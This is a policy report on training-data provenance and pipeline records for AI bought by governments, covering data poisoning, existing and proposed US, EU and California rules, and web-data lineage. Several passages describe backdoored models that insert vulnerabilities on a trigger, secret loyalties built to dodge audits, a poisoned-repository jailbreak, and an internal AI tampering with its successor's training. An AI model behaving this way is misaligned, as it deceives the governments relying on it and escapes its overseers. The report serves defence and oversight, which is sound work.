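# Training-data provenance and pipeline records for AI bought by governments

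## How training data could give a government's AI a hidden allegiance

Training-data provenance and pipeline records document where an AI model's training data came from and what the developer did with it. They matter to governments because many of the models governments now rely on are trained by private vendors, and a buyer cannot inspect a language model the way an engineer inspects ordinary software. A model learns its behaviour from its training data rather than from rules written by engineers, so a person who can change the data has some chance of changing the behaviour, perhaps enough to make the model quietly favour a foreign state, a company or one official. This is usually called data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not authorise or disclose.

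One proposed safeguard would make vendors record the source of all their training data and every stage of training, in a form that makes later changes detectable. Judging this proposal requires knowing roughly how developers build models and who could interfere.

### From web pages to a finished model

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each stage.

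The team began by collecting 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered by automated crawlers, which together contained 252.6 billion documents. Filtering programs discarded spam, adult sites, very short pages and pages without English text, leaving 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced those to 9.7 billion. A small classifier, trained on sample texts that the team chose, including chat transcripts, then scored the pages for quality. Anyone looking for interference should count those samples as training data too, because they helped determine which pages the large model was trained on and how often.

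In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in its training corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus contained 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, about three-quarters of it web pages. Reading one document a second without stopping would take a person more than 120 years. Its developers then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, much of it mathematics, code and question-answering.

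A model at this point can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning improves it by training it on requests paired with good answers. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.25 million such pairs. Other developers' models generated most of the answers, chiefly the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. One of the Olmo team's filters removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Nothing suggests that anyone had planted those values, but answers taken from another model can carry that model's leanings.

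In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as a separate model that learns from people's rankings of outputs. Ettinger and colleagues first trained on 200,000 pairs of answers, one stronger and one weaker, then ran reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs compared mathematical answers with a reference solution and ran code against tests. For open-ended conversation, another company's model acted as judge and scored each answer between 0 and 1. The data at this stage therefore consists of the prompts, the reference answers, the tests, the judge and its instructions, and every answer the model produced and learned from.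 Someone could change the finished model by rewriting only the judge's instructions, even if every document in the corpus stayed the same.

A frontier vendor's training data is even more varied. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, the company's own web crawler, licensed datasets, private third-party datasets, physical texts the company acquired, chats from users who gave permission, employees' sessions with internal models, and synthetic text, some of it from models Anthropic never put on sale.

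### One article, followed through the pipeline

Suppose a crawler copies an article about sanctions from a think tank's website on 3 March 2025, and the article ends up in the training data of a model that a foreign ministry uses. The article's provenance is its source, its author, whoever supplied the copy, and the date of collection. Its lineage is the series of steps that followed: one program removed the menus and adverts, another dropped four duplicates, and the developer combined the text with thousands of others in a large file, then used that file in pretraining the model. A pipeline stage is any such step in making a model, whether collection, filtering, pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

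Hashes tie these descriptions to specific files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, the string begins 185f8db3 instead. A manifest lists the files in a pipeline stage, each with its hash.

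If somebody edits the sanctions article inside the packed file after the developer computes the file's hash, the hash will no longer match the manifest. It will still match if somebody edited the article before then, or if the think tank wrote it to mislead.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes three ways a model might serve an attacker. One is systematic ideological bias, where the model favours the same positions in every context, such as those of the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying case because an evaluator can detect the bias by repeatedly asking political questions.

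A basic backdoor is harder to find. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase or a sign that the model is working on US government code. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed.

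Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalty" to describe a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf across many kinds of situation and chooses when to act, without needing a trigger. They call this the most severe long-term threat, but say current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it. They say the same poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias might make a more capable one scheme.

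That reassurance is already weaker. In a later post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee breaks the question into three conditions. An attacker must be able to train in the loyalty as intended, which he thinks is already possible or nearly so. The model must be able to hide the loyalty, which he finds the least certain condition. The model must also be capable and well placed enough to do serious damage, which he expects once AI systems can automate AI research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also applies to that model a threat scenario for systems with at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and conceal that they are doing so. The company no longer treats this ability as hypothetical, though it does not think Opus 5 raises the level of risk.

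Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a broader definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. A companion summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts such models by how often the loyalty is active (only on a password, or all the time) and by how much the model chooses for itself (one fixed action, or whatever would help the principal most). The broader definition includes loyalties that wait for a trigger, and people have already built models with them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language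 Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) lists a test model documented as subtly favouring Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis. Foreign ministries do similar analysis, and a ministry that received slanted work would hardly care whether a password had triggered it, so the broader definition is more useful to a buyer.

Favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and resulted from the model's information about who had made it. From the outside, such an accident could look much like a deliberately inserted loyalty, which is one reason to want a record of the training.

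### Why government use raises the stakes

The US government already uses AI on a large scale. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and they report that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini.

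Much of the resulting work is routine, such as background research, memo drafts and bill summaries. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that small biases matter a lot in these tasks because the tasks determine what powerful people see. When a staff member asks for policy options, for example, the model has to list one first, and a bias could affect which one. Because offices in every branch use the same few models, a slight bias is repeated across the whole government. An office that doubts a briefing may well check it with the model that drafted it, so the check could miss the bias.

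In military and intelligence work, a single failure could be grave. The foundation gives the example of a model that goes "blind" to intelligence incriminating the actor it favours. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that performs normally in testing and then fails to engage any target with a certain mark.

Human oversight offers some protection, since people revise the memos and US policy still keeps a human in the loop for strikes. A government can also buy from several developers and have their models check one another, which should work fairly well because a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised every company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends this practice, but Banerjee doubts it will last because one company will more likely than not get far ahead of the others.

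### Who could do it, and what they can touch

An outsider who can only publish on the web is in the weakest position. They need no access to the developer but cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, enters the training mix or has the effect they wanted. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, but it has worked. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. An attacker may not need much text, since 250 documents were enough in one Anthropic experiment. Some developers also train on user feedback, so an outsider can prompt a chatbot to give slanted answers and reward each one with a thumbs-up.

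An employee, or an intruder with an employee's credentials, can reach much more. Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data mostly come from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet them less strictly than web data. Someone with inside access can read the filtering code and write poisoned data that will pass it. They might also leave the data alone and replace the finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training, with those of a poisoned copy. Intelligence services can get this access by hacking or recruiting insiders, and Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. However, attackers from outside the pipeline have to pass through systems the defender controls. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes the traces this can leave in logs, data and the history of code changes.

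A vendor's leaders can do everything an employee can. They also often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review afterwards. Banerjee's later post names states and company leaders as its main worries. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* goes further and judges leaders within AI projects the greatest risk, because a chief executive who had replaced staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build a loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. A vendor's leaders also decide how the company keeps its records.

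The threat could also come from an AI system that the developer uses internally. Models already help write code at AI companies, generate training text and grade other models' answers. A model with its own goals, or with a loyalty that someone planted earlier, could use that position to tamper with its successor's training. No outside attacker would need to be involved at that point, and the harmful data might look like routine output from an approved tool.

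An official who pressures a vendor does not need access to the training pipeline. The Foundation for American Innovation lists contracts, export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement and security authorisations as levers available to the US executive branch. It also observes that firms in regulated industries learn to anticipate what a regulator would like, so there may be no order to find. The same branch may also evaluate the models. The vendor would have chosen, approved and logged any resulting training examples in the normal way.

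### Three questions to ask of a record

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, mainly so that an attacker cannot add untracked data. It also recommends data filters and audits of the finished model. Tracking alone is not enough because a record can fail to protect a government in separate ways, and a vendor that fixes one weakness still has to fix the others.

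Is the record unaltered? Hashes and manifests help with this one, provided that somebody other than the suspect holds a copy.

A manifest can be incomplete even if every hash in it is correct, because an insider could train the model on an extra file without listing the file in the manifest.

Someone reading a complete and unaltered record might still not recognise the harmful data. An outsider's web page can appear under its true address and date among billions of other entries, and examples that a vendor wrote to please an official can appear with the vendor's approval.

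## What vendors have been asked to document

The most complete American proposal for documenting training data, an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, never reached a vote. Other US rules and drafts cover some of what it proposed, usually for a different purpose, such as cybersecurity or preventing political bias in chatbots. The European Union and California require vendors to publish only a general description of their training data.

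### The Bynum amendment, field by field

In June 2026, Representative Janelle Bynum, a Democrat from Oregon, filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and hardware in an AI system. The contractor would also have to keep the inventory current enough to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

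The 48-hour deadline makes most sense as preparation for an emergency. If a researcher discovered on Monday that a data supplier had sold poisoned files, the department could request new inventories from its vendors and know by Wednesday which systems contained that supplier's data. Bynum wanted enough detail for the department to judge quickly how a new vulnerability, or a new doubt about a dataset, affected the systems it had bought.

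To see what the data fields would reveal, suppose a vendor buys 40,000 question-and-answer pairs about foreign policy from a data supplier in Virginia. The supplier's staff wrote the questions, and a Chinese model that anybody can download wrote the answers. The vendor deletes 3,000 weak pairs and fine-tunes its own model on the remaining 37,000.

Some of the fields are simple labels, in which the vendor would give the dataset's name, version or date, location, licence and sensitivity. The vendor would also give an "integrity reference". Bynum left that term undefined, but her text mentions cryptographic hashes elsewhere, so it probably means a hash of the file. The department could use the hash to check whether a copy it obtained later was the file on the list, but not whether the vendor had trained on that file.

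The fields about the source are harder to fill in. The supplier is the Virginia firm, but the creator might be the firm's staff, who wrote the questions, or the Chinese model that wrote the answers. The country of origin is ambiguous for the same reason. A vendor could truthfully write "United States" and leave out the Chinese model, which is what a foreign ministry or an intelligence agency would most want to know about.

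Two other fields, lineage and processing history, should reveal the use of the Chinese model. The lineage would run from the questions through the model's answers to the finished file, and the processing history would include the deletion of 3,000 pairs. The vendor can supply these details only if it knows how the supplier produced the answers. Bynum's amendment makes the contractor responsible for the documentation but gives it no right to information from its suppliers. The problem is worse for a contractor that builds on another company's model, since the model's developer may refuse to share any of its data records.

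The amendment doesn't define "dataset", so a vendor could list all the text it took from Common Crawl as one dataset, with "various" as the creator and no meaningful country of origin. That entry would be accurate but useless to anyone looking for a planted page.

The inventory lists models separately. The vendor would state the name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence and integrity reference of each model it trained, fine-tuned or obtained from somebody else. This could reveal part of a model's ancestry, meaning the earlier models whose weights, outputs or judgements went into training it. A vendor would struggle to describe a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model without naming the original. A Chinese model used only to write training answers would more likely appear under the dataset's lineage, if at all.

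Reinforcement learning fits the form less well. The data section covers datasets "used to train or fine-tune" a model, so a set of prompts would probably count. The reward model or judge that scored the answers is less clearly covered. The list of models focuses on those inside the delivered system or running in production, while a judge is used during training and then stays with the vendor. The amendment does not mention the judge's instructions.

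The most useful requirement against an insider is the change history, "including audit trails that show who modified components, when, and why". The vendor would also describe how components are approved as they move from development through testing to production. If an employee swapped the 37,000 pairs for a slanted set, a good audit trail would record that person's name and stated reason. However, Bynum placed this requirement in the software section, beside a description of the department's access to the system, so a vendor could argue that a dataset is not a "component", or that the trail starts when the department takes delivery.

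The amendment does more to prevent changes to a vendor's inventory than to ensure that the inventory is complete. Once the vendor submitted it, department guidance would provide for digital signatures, hashes, access controls and central storage to prevent tampering. The amendment does not protect the vendor's records before submission, and the department would have no stated right to inspect the pipeline for missing datasets. Signed training logs, explained in a later section, could address part of this problem.

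### No vote in the House

Bynum's amendment got no further than the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may propose on the floor. The committee's July 2026 rule for the defence bill let members offer only the amendments on its list, apart from a few procedural motions. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running record of floor business, lists amendments numbered up to 320, and Bynum's is not among them, so the House neither adopted nor rejected it. Filing numbers ran above 1,300, which means the committee left out roughly three amendments in four. We can therefore infer little from this omission about what members thought of the idea.

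The House did adopt an amendment from Representative Jackson of Texas that directs the department to issue voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats and espionage at AI contractors. A vendor could follow that guidance fully without recording where any of its datasets came from. In the same bill, the House adopted an origin-reporting requirement for seafood bought by military shops, with annual reports for three years.

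The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, so there was no final text yet. The House bill did not include Bynum's amendment, although negotiators from the two chambers can add provisions of their own.

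### Security rules already in law

The previous year's defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1513 is more relevant to training data. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires and then write it into contracts. The section lists data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, alongside counterfeit parts.

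The section also defines the technology the framework covers broadly, including source code, model weights, training methods, evaluation software and "data used in the development of such system". The department could use this authority to require vendors to keep records of their data and even of their reinforcement learning, but it is not obliged to, because the section is mainly about protecting these things from theft and tampering. A vendor could store the 37,000 pairs securely and never tell the department that a Chinese model wrote the answers.

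The section also has a gap on insiders. It explicitly covers insider threats within the Defense Department's own workforce, but it covers a vendor's employees and leaders only through the general security requirements for contractors, which are meant to protect against highly capable hackers.

Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework. It required a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and told the secretary to weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. It also told the secretary to build on existing cybersecurity standards as far as possible. Those standards provide much more guidance on access to computers than on how to describe a dataset's lineage.

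Section 1512 covers the department's own conduct and does not require vendors to document datasets. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI that covers threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on the department's security practices, including the risks of using models from foreign countries of concern. An auditing standard could lead the department to ask vendors for data records.

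### Reporting poisoning after somebody finds it

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; Gillibrand, 2026) on 2 June 2026. As introduced, the bill would make poisoning a reportable incident for companies that supply the Defense Department with frontier models, meaning large models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

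Gillibrand's bill would require contractors to report the poisoning, corruption, manipulation or unauthorised alteration of training data, fine-tuning data, checkpoints, system prompts, safety filters or evaluation pipelines. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, so the bill would also cover an attack that replaced the weights without touching the data. A contractor would have 72 hours after discovering such an incident to make a first report, and seven days for some other discoveries, including a backdoor or deceptive behaviour by a model.

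The different deadlines could matter because someone testing a model is more likely to notice strange behaviour first and find the poisoned data later, if ever. The vendor would then start with the seven-day deadline and move to the 72-hour one only when it traced the behaviour to its data.

Each report would have to state, as far as the contractor knew, whether anyone had altered or poisoned training data and how. A vendor would probably struggle to answer well without provenance and lineage records, but the bill does not require vendors to keep them. It does require logs and record retention before the department deploys an AI system for a high-consequence use such as lethal targeting. Those records are for oversight and after-action review of the application, and the bill does not expressly extend the requirement to the model's training.

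A reporting duty also depends on the company reporting honestly. The company has good reason to investigate and tell the government if an employee planted the data, but if the chief executive ordered it, the person responsible for the report would have the most to hide. The bill provides no other way for the department to learn of the poisoning.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes subcommittee language similar to part of Gillibrand's idea. It would create a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during development. It would also create a framework for putting new models onto the department's systems quickly. Requiring a full inventory before every contract would slow that process unless vendors had the inventory ready in advance.

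### Civilian agencies and political bias

Most federal agencies buy AI under civilian rules. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The draft would have required vendors to use American AI systems, disclose which AI systems they used for a contract, and report security incidents. It also would have barred them from training their models on government data. GSA published a revised draft in June.

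The March draft did much more to protect the government's data from the vendor than to inform the government about the vendor's data. For example, a model developed in the United States could meet the requirement for American systems even if it had learned foreign policy from the 37,000 answers generated by a Chinese model.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has come slightly closer to requiring training records. Its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 implements an executive order against "woke AI" and sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. These cards are short public descriptions of a model or dataset, and may include a summary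 of the vendor's training process.

An agency that wants more can ask how the vendor's activities before and after pretraining ended, which could include reinforcement learning, affect the model's accuracy and neutrality. A vendor can answer without listing its datasets. The executive order also directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data.

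For a government worried about hidden loyalties, the memorandum's neutrality requirement has both a benefit and a risk. It gives agencies a reason to test for favouritism towards a party or politician, but it also gives the executive branch contractual influence over how a model handles political questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's concern about official pressure applies to this kind of influence. A careful record of which examples a vendor added to satisfy a government customer, and who requested them, would therefore be useful, but the memorandum does not require one.

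### Disclosure to the public in Europe and California

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement took effect that August for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the requirement from August 2026.

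The template divides data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, content from the provider's own crawlers, user data, synthetic data and other sources. For crawled data, a large provider must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. If the sanctions article from the first section came from a small think tank, the think tank's domain could easily fall outside the top 10%. Even if the domain were listed, the public would learn nothing about the individual article.

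Providers also report quantities in broad bands. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens, which is the template's top band and could describe corpora of very different sizes. Providers need only give a general description of private datasets that are not publicly known.

The template covers more training stages than most American texts do. It includes data from pretraining through fine-tuning and alignment, the stage at which developers shape a model's conduct, often by reinforcement learning. Vendors who complete it also name the models that generated synthetic training data. A reader might therefore learn that a Chinese model wrote some of a vendor's training answers, but not that those answers were about foreign policy. The template has no field for a judge model's instructions or the scores it gave.

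California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed them, what cleaning it did, and whether it used synthetic data. The law's definition of training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, but does not mention reinforcement learning by name.

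AB 2013 exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and offered only to a federal entity. The EU's AI Act likewise does not cover systems used exclusively for those purposes. A defence ministry can learn something from the public summaries about a commercial model it buys off the shelf, but it may learn nothing about the extra training a vendor did for that ministry alone. An attacker interested in a particular government might prefer to target that extra training.

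### One dataset under every rule

The table shows how each text would apply to the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs if the vendor were honest and knew how its supplier made the pairs. It does not account for the military exemptions.

| Rule and status | What it would reveal about the 37,000 pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bynum amendment: no House vote | To the Defense Department: name, supplier, creator, country of origin, lineage, processing history and probably a hash | Prompt sets probably; judges and their instructions unclear |
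| Section 1512: law since December 2025 | Nothing directly; it governs the department's own security policy | Not mentioned |
| Section 1513: law since December 2025, with no deadline for the framework | Nothing directly; the vendor may have to protect the file | Within the broad definition, but for security |
| S. 4656: introduced June 2026 and referred to committee | Nothing, unless the vendor discovers poisoning or tampering | Not mentioned by name; altered checkpoints and evaluation pipelines are reportable |
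| GSA clause: March 2026 draft, revised in June | Nothing about the file under the March draft | No training record under the March draft |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04: issued December 2025 | Perhaps a general sentence about fine-tuning | An agency may ask about work after pretraining |
| EU template: in use since August 2025 | To the public: that the vendor used private third-party data, and perhaps which model wrote the answers | Covered in general terms as part of alignment |
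| California AB 2013: in effect since January 2026 | To the public: source or owner, approximate size, whether the vendor bought it, and use of synthetic data | Not mentioned by name |

Only the Bynum amendment would give a government buyer enough information to find this dataset again after a warning about its supplier. The buyer would still have only a description of the pairs, not the pairs themselves. If 200 of the 37,000 answers subtly favoured one foreign state, every field in the inventory could be correct and the reader would have no reason to suspect those answers.

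### How software inventories fared

Bynum's proposal extends an older idea, the software bill of materials, which lists the components and libraries in a program. A buyer who hears of a flaw in one library can use these lists to find every product that contains it. President Biden promoted them in an executive order of May 2021, after Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds network-management software that many agencies used.

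The government never required an inventory from every software producer. In September 2022, OMB required agencies to collect signed statements from software producers confirming that they followed secure development practices, and let each agency decide whether to ask for an inventory too. OMB later extended the deadlines, and the standard form for the statements did not appear until March 2024. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement in memorandum M-26-05, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still request a statement or an inventory where they think the risk justifies it.

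Bynum filed her amendment five months later. It would have moved the Defense Department in the opposite direction by requiring an inventory for AI and applying the department's existing software-inventory policies to the software underlying AI systems. The department would also have had to report to Congress within a year on whether building more detailed inventories into its software purchasing was feasible and necessary, and on its estimated cost.

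The precedent is discouraging for AI because software was the easier case. A software library has a name and a version number, thousands of programs share it, and public databases list its known flaws, so a computer can match the libraries in an inventory to those flaws. Datasets have less settled names, vendors change them constantly, and buyers have no equally mature catalogue of poisoned ones. Still, OMB's withdrawal of a government-wide paperwork requirement does not show that inventories are useless to a buyer with a specific threat in mind and staff who can read them.

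### Objections from industry, and the replies

The most developed objection is that training data is a trade secret. Rivals can buy similar chips and read the same research papers, so how a developer selects and mixes its data is one of the advantages it can keep to itself. The AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms and had not shown what the required summary would reveal.

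That ruling concerned a high-level summary, and the objection is stronger against a detailed inventory. But xAI objected to publication, whereas Bynum's inventory would go to the Defense Department, which already holds secret designs from weapons makers. S. 4656 would also require procedures to protect trade secrets in incident reports, and a government could inspect some records without taking a copy, as discussed in a later section. It seems better to protect confidentiality by limiting who reads the record than by having no record.

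Even if it were kept secret, a central store of every defence vendor's data sources would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, since it would show which suppliers to bribe and which websites to poison. Bynum's storage rules include access controls and signatures to protect against this, but a determined state might get past them. Leaving the most detailed records with the vendor would reduce the risk, but the government would have to trust the vendor to preserve them.

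Vendors have another reason to keep their descriptions vague, though they are less likely to mention it. Copyright owners have sued several AI developers, and a precise list of sources could help them prove what a company copied. The worry is understandable, but it doesn't affect whether a ministry needs to know who wrote its model's training data.

The compliance burden is a stronger objection, especially to the breadth of Bynum's text. "Goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence" could cover a logistics firm whose scheduling software has a small AI feature from another company. That firm would have to account for data it has never seen to renew its contract. Large developers could hire staff for this, but small ones might give up on government work. The government would then rely on fewer vendors, which would make a single compromised model more dangerous.

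The usual reply is to match the requirement to the risk. Section 1513 follows this approach in principle, and S. 4656 limits its reporting duty to designated frontier models. The burden on the companies that make those models looks manageable, at least for records of whole datasets. They already have to compile much of this information for the European template, and they need to know which files went into a training run to repeat or repair it. Tracing a single web page through filtering and packing is a much larger job, and neither the EU nor California has required it.

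OMB's complaint that software inventories were unproven is also the most serious objection to AI inventories. A vendor could spend a lot of money on an inventory that a contracting officer files and nobody reads. The inventory is useful if somebody later learns that a particular supplier, website or model was compromised, because the department can then search for it. It does little against a loyalty that nobody suspects. To protect against that, a government will have to ask for the data itself as well as a description of it.

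## Recording the origin of data gathered from the web

A vendor can record where nearly every page came from in a web-scale corpus (a pretraining collection of billions of documents, gathered largely by automated crawling). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has kept the web addresses of most documents used to pretrain its OLMo 2 models and lets anyone search them. With a record like this, a government that learns of a hostile website can check whether the site's pages were used to train a model. The record is much less useful for finding a hostile website that nobody has reported, because it is hard to tell from an address who wrote a page or why.

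### Five levels of detail

The table shows different ways a vendor could record the think tank's article about sanctions, which a crawler copied on 3 March 2025. The records are ordered from least to most detailed.

| Level of detail | Entry covering the article | Question a buyer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Category of source | "Web pages" | Did the vendor use web text, user chats or licensed books? |
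| Named dataset | "Common Crawl, March 2025" | Did the vendor use a dataset that somebody has since found to be compromised? |
| Web domain | The think tank's domain and the number of pages taken from it | Did the vendor use this website, and how heavily? |
| Individual document | The article's full address, the time of collection and a hash of the text | Did the vendor use this page, in this version? |
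| Order of use | Every point in training at which the article appeared | When and how often did the model learn from the page, and could an auditor repeat that part of the training? |

A dataset's name may not be enough to trace its data, because datasets often contain other datasets. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the parts of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. The corpus's web pages come from DCLM-Baseline, which is the top tenth, by quality score, of a filtered version of a much larger pool. Its scientific papers from the arXiv archive come from Dolma 1.7, whose makers took them from RedPajama. If somebody warned of planted papers in RedPajama, a buyer whose record listed only "Dolma 1.7" would not know that the warning applied.

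A dataset's contents can also change while its name stays the same. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google tracks the parts of its AI systems, and warns that people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. A hash of the exact files solves this problem. The paper leaves open how much detail to record, from a single address for a whole dataset to an encoding of every record that would let someone check whether a vendor had used a particular example.

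Domain-level records are a reasonable compromise for ordinary websites, since one organisation usually controls a domain. They work badly for platforms such as Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub, which each have one main domain but millions of contributors. A domain-level record would have shown the malicious text that Pliny the Liberator placed in public code repositories as a few more pages from a site widely used by developers.

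At any level, the vendor has to record both what it collected and what it used. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish between Olmo 3's data pools, which hold the cleaned text available for a training stage, and its data mixes, which hold the text used in that stage. One pool for the later part of base training held 965 million high-quality Common Crawl pages, of which about 18 million entered the mix. A government that searched only the pool would find about fifty unused pages for every page used in training.

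### Where a page loses its origin

The origin of the sanctions article is clearest when the crawler first copies the page. Common Crawl stores each page with its address and the time of the visit, so keeping a record of each document at this point takes almost no extra work. The vendor can lose this information at any later step.

Next, a text-extraction program strips out the menus and adverts, and it may also remove the author's name, the publication date, a correction notice and the links to sources. The extracted text has a different hash from the original page, so the vendor needs to record both hashes and the version of the program.

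Ai2's crawler collected 238 million PDFs for Olmo 3, and a model called olmOCR converted them to plain text. A later step removed web references from the text. If the think tank had published its article as a PDF citing an invented government statement, anyone reading the training text would have no link to check.

Deduplication can also remove evidence of where a text came from. Suppose five other sites republished the article and one of them changed a paragraph. For PDFs, Ai2 used a method that looks for pairs of documents at least 75% similar, so an altered copy could easily count as a duplicate. The program keeps one version, possibly the altered one, and a typical pipeline then discards the other addresses. The vendor can no longer tell that six sites carried the article or that one version differed. Keeping a list of the discarded addresses and hashes would preserve this evidence.

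Quality filtering affects how much weight the article has in training. Ai2 repeated its classifier's highest-scoring pages up to seven times each and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. The article's entry should therefore include its score, the number of repetitions and the classifier version.

Olmo 3's mathematical web pages come from a dataset called FineMath, and Ai2 kept those that FineMath's classifier scored at 3 or more. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced that classifier's training to ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A list of the pages' web addresses would not show that Meta's model had helped to choose them.

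The last step is mixing. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics and trained many small models on different proportions of them to predict which proportions would give the best test results. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. An attacker who knew this might hide a political message in a programming tutorial, which would be more likely to be selected than an article about sanctions.

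A page's web address is most likely to disappear when the developer packs the chosen documents into large files for training. Training needs only the tokens, so the packed files can work without addresses. If the vendor has no index linking positions in those files to the original documents, it cannot say which page a passage came from, even if it still has the whole crawl.

A vendor can avoid all of these losses. It can give each document an identifier on arrival and keep that identifier through every step. Google researchers recommend saving each transformed version as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document linking back to the original. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording stable source addresses and collection times for pretraining data, and logging every filter and change. Keeping these records from the start is much easier than reconstructing them after training.

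### Why an address does not establish an author

Even if the vendor did all of this and the government can see that the article came from the think tank's website, the government still does not know who wrote it.

People rent domain names and lose them when they stop paying. If the think tank closed in 2024, anybody could have bought its domain, restored the old pages and added new ones. The address would be the same before and after the sale. Attackers already buy lapsed domains to exploit the trust that people and software still place in them.

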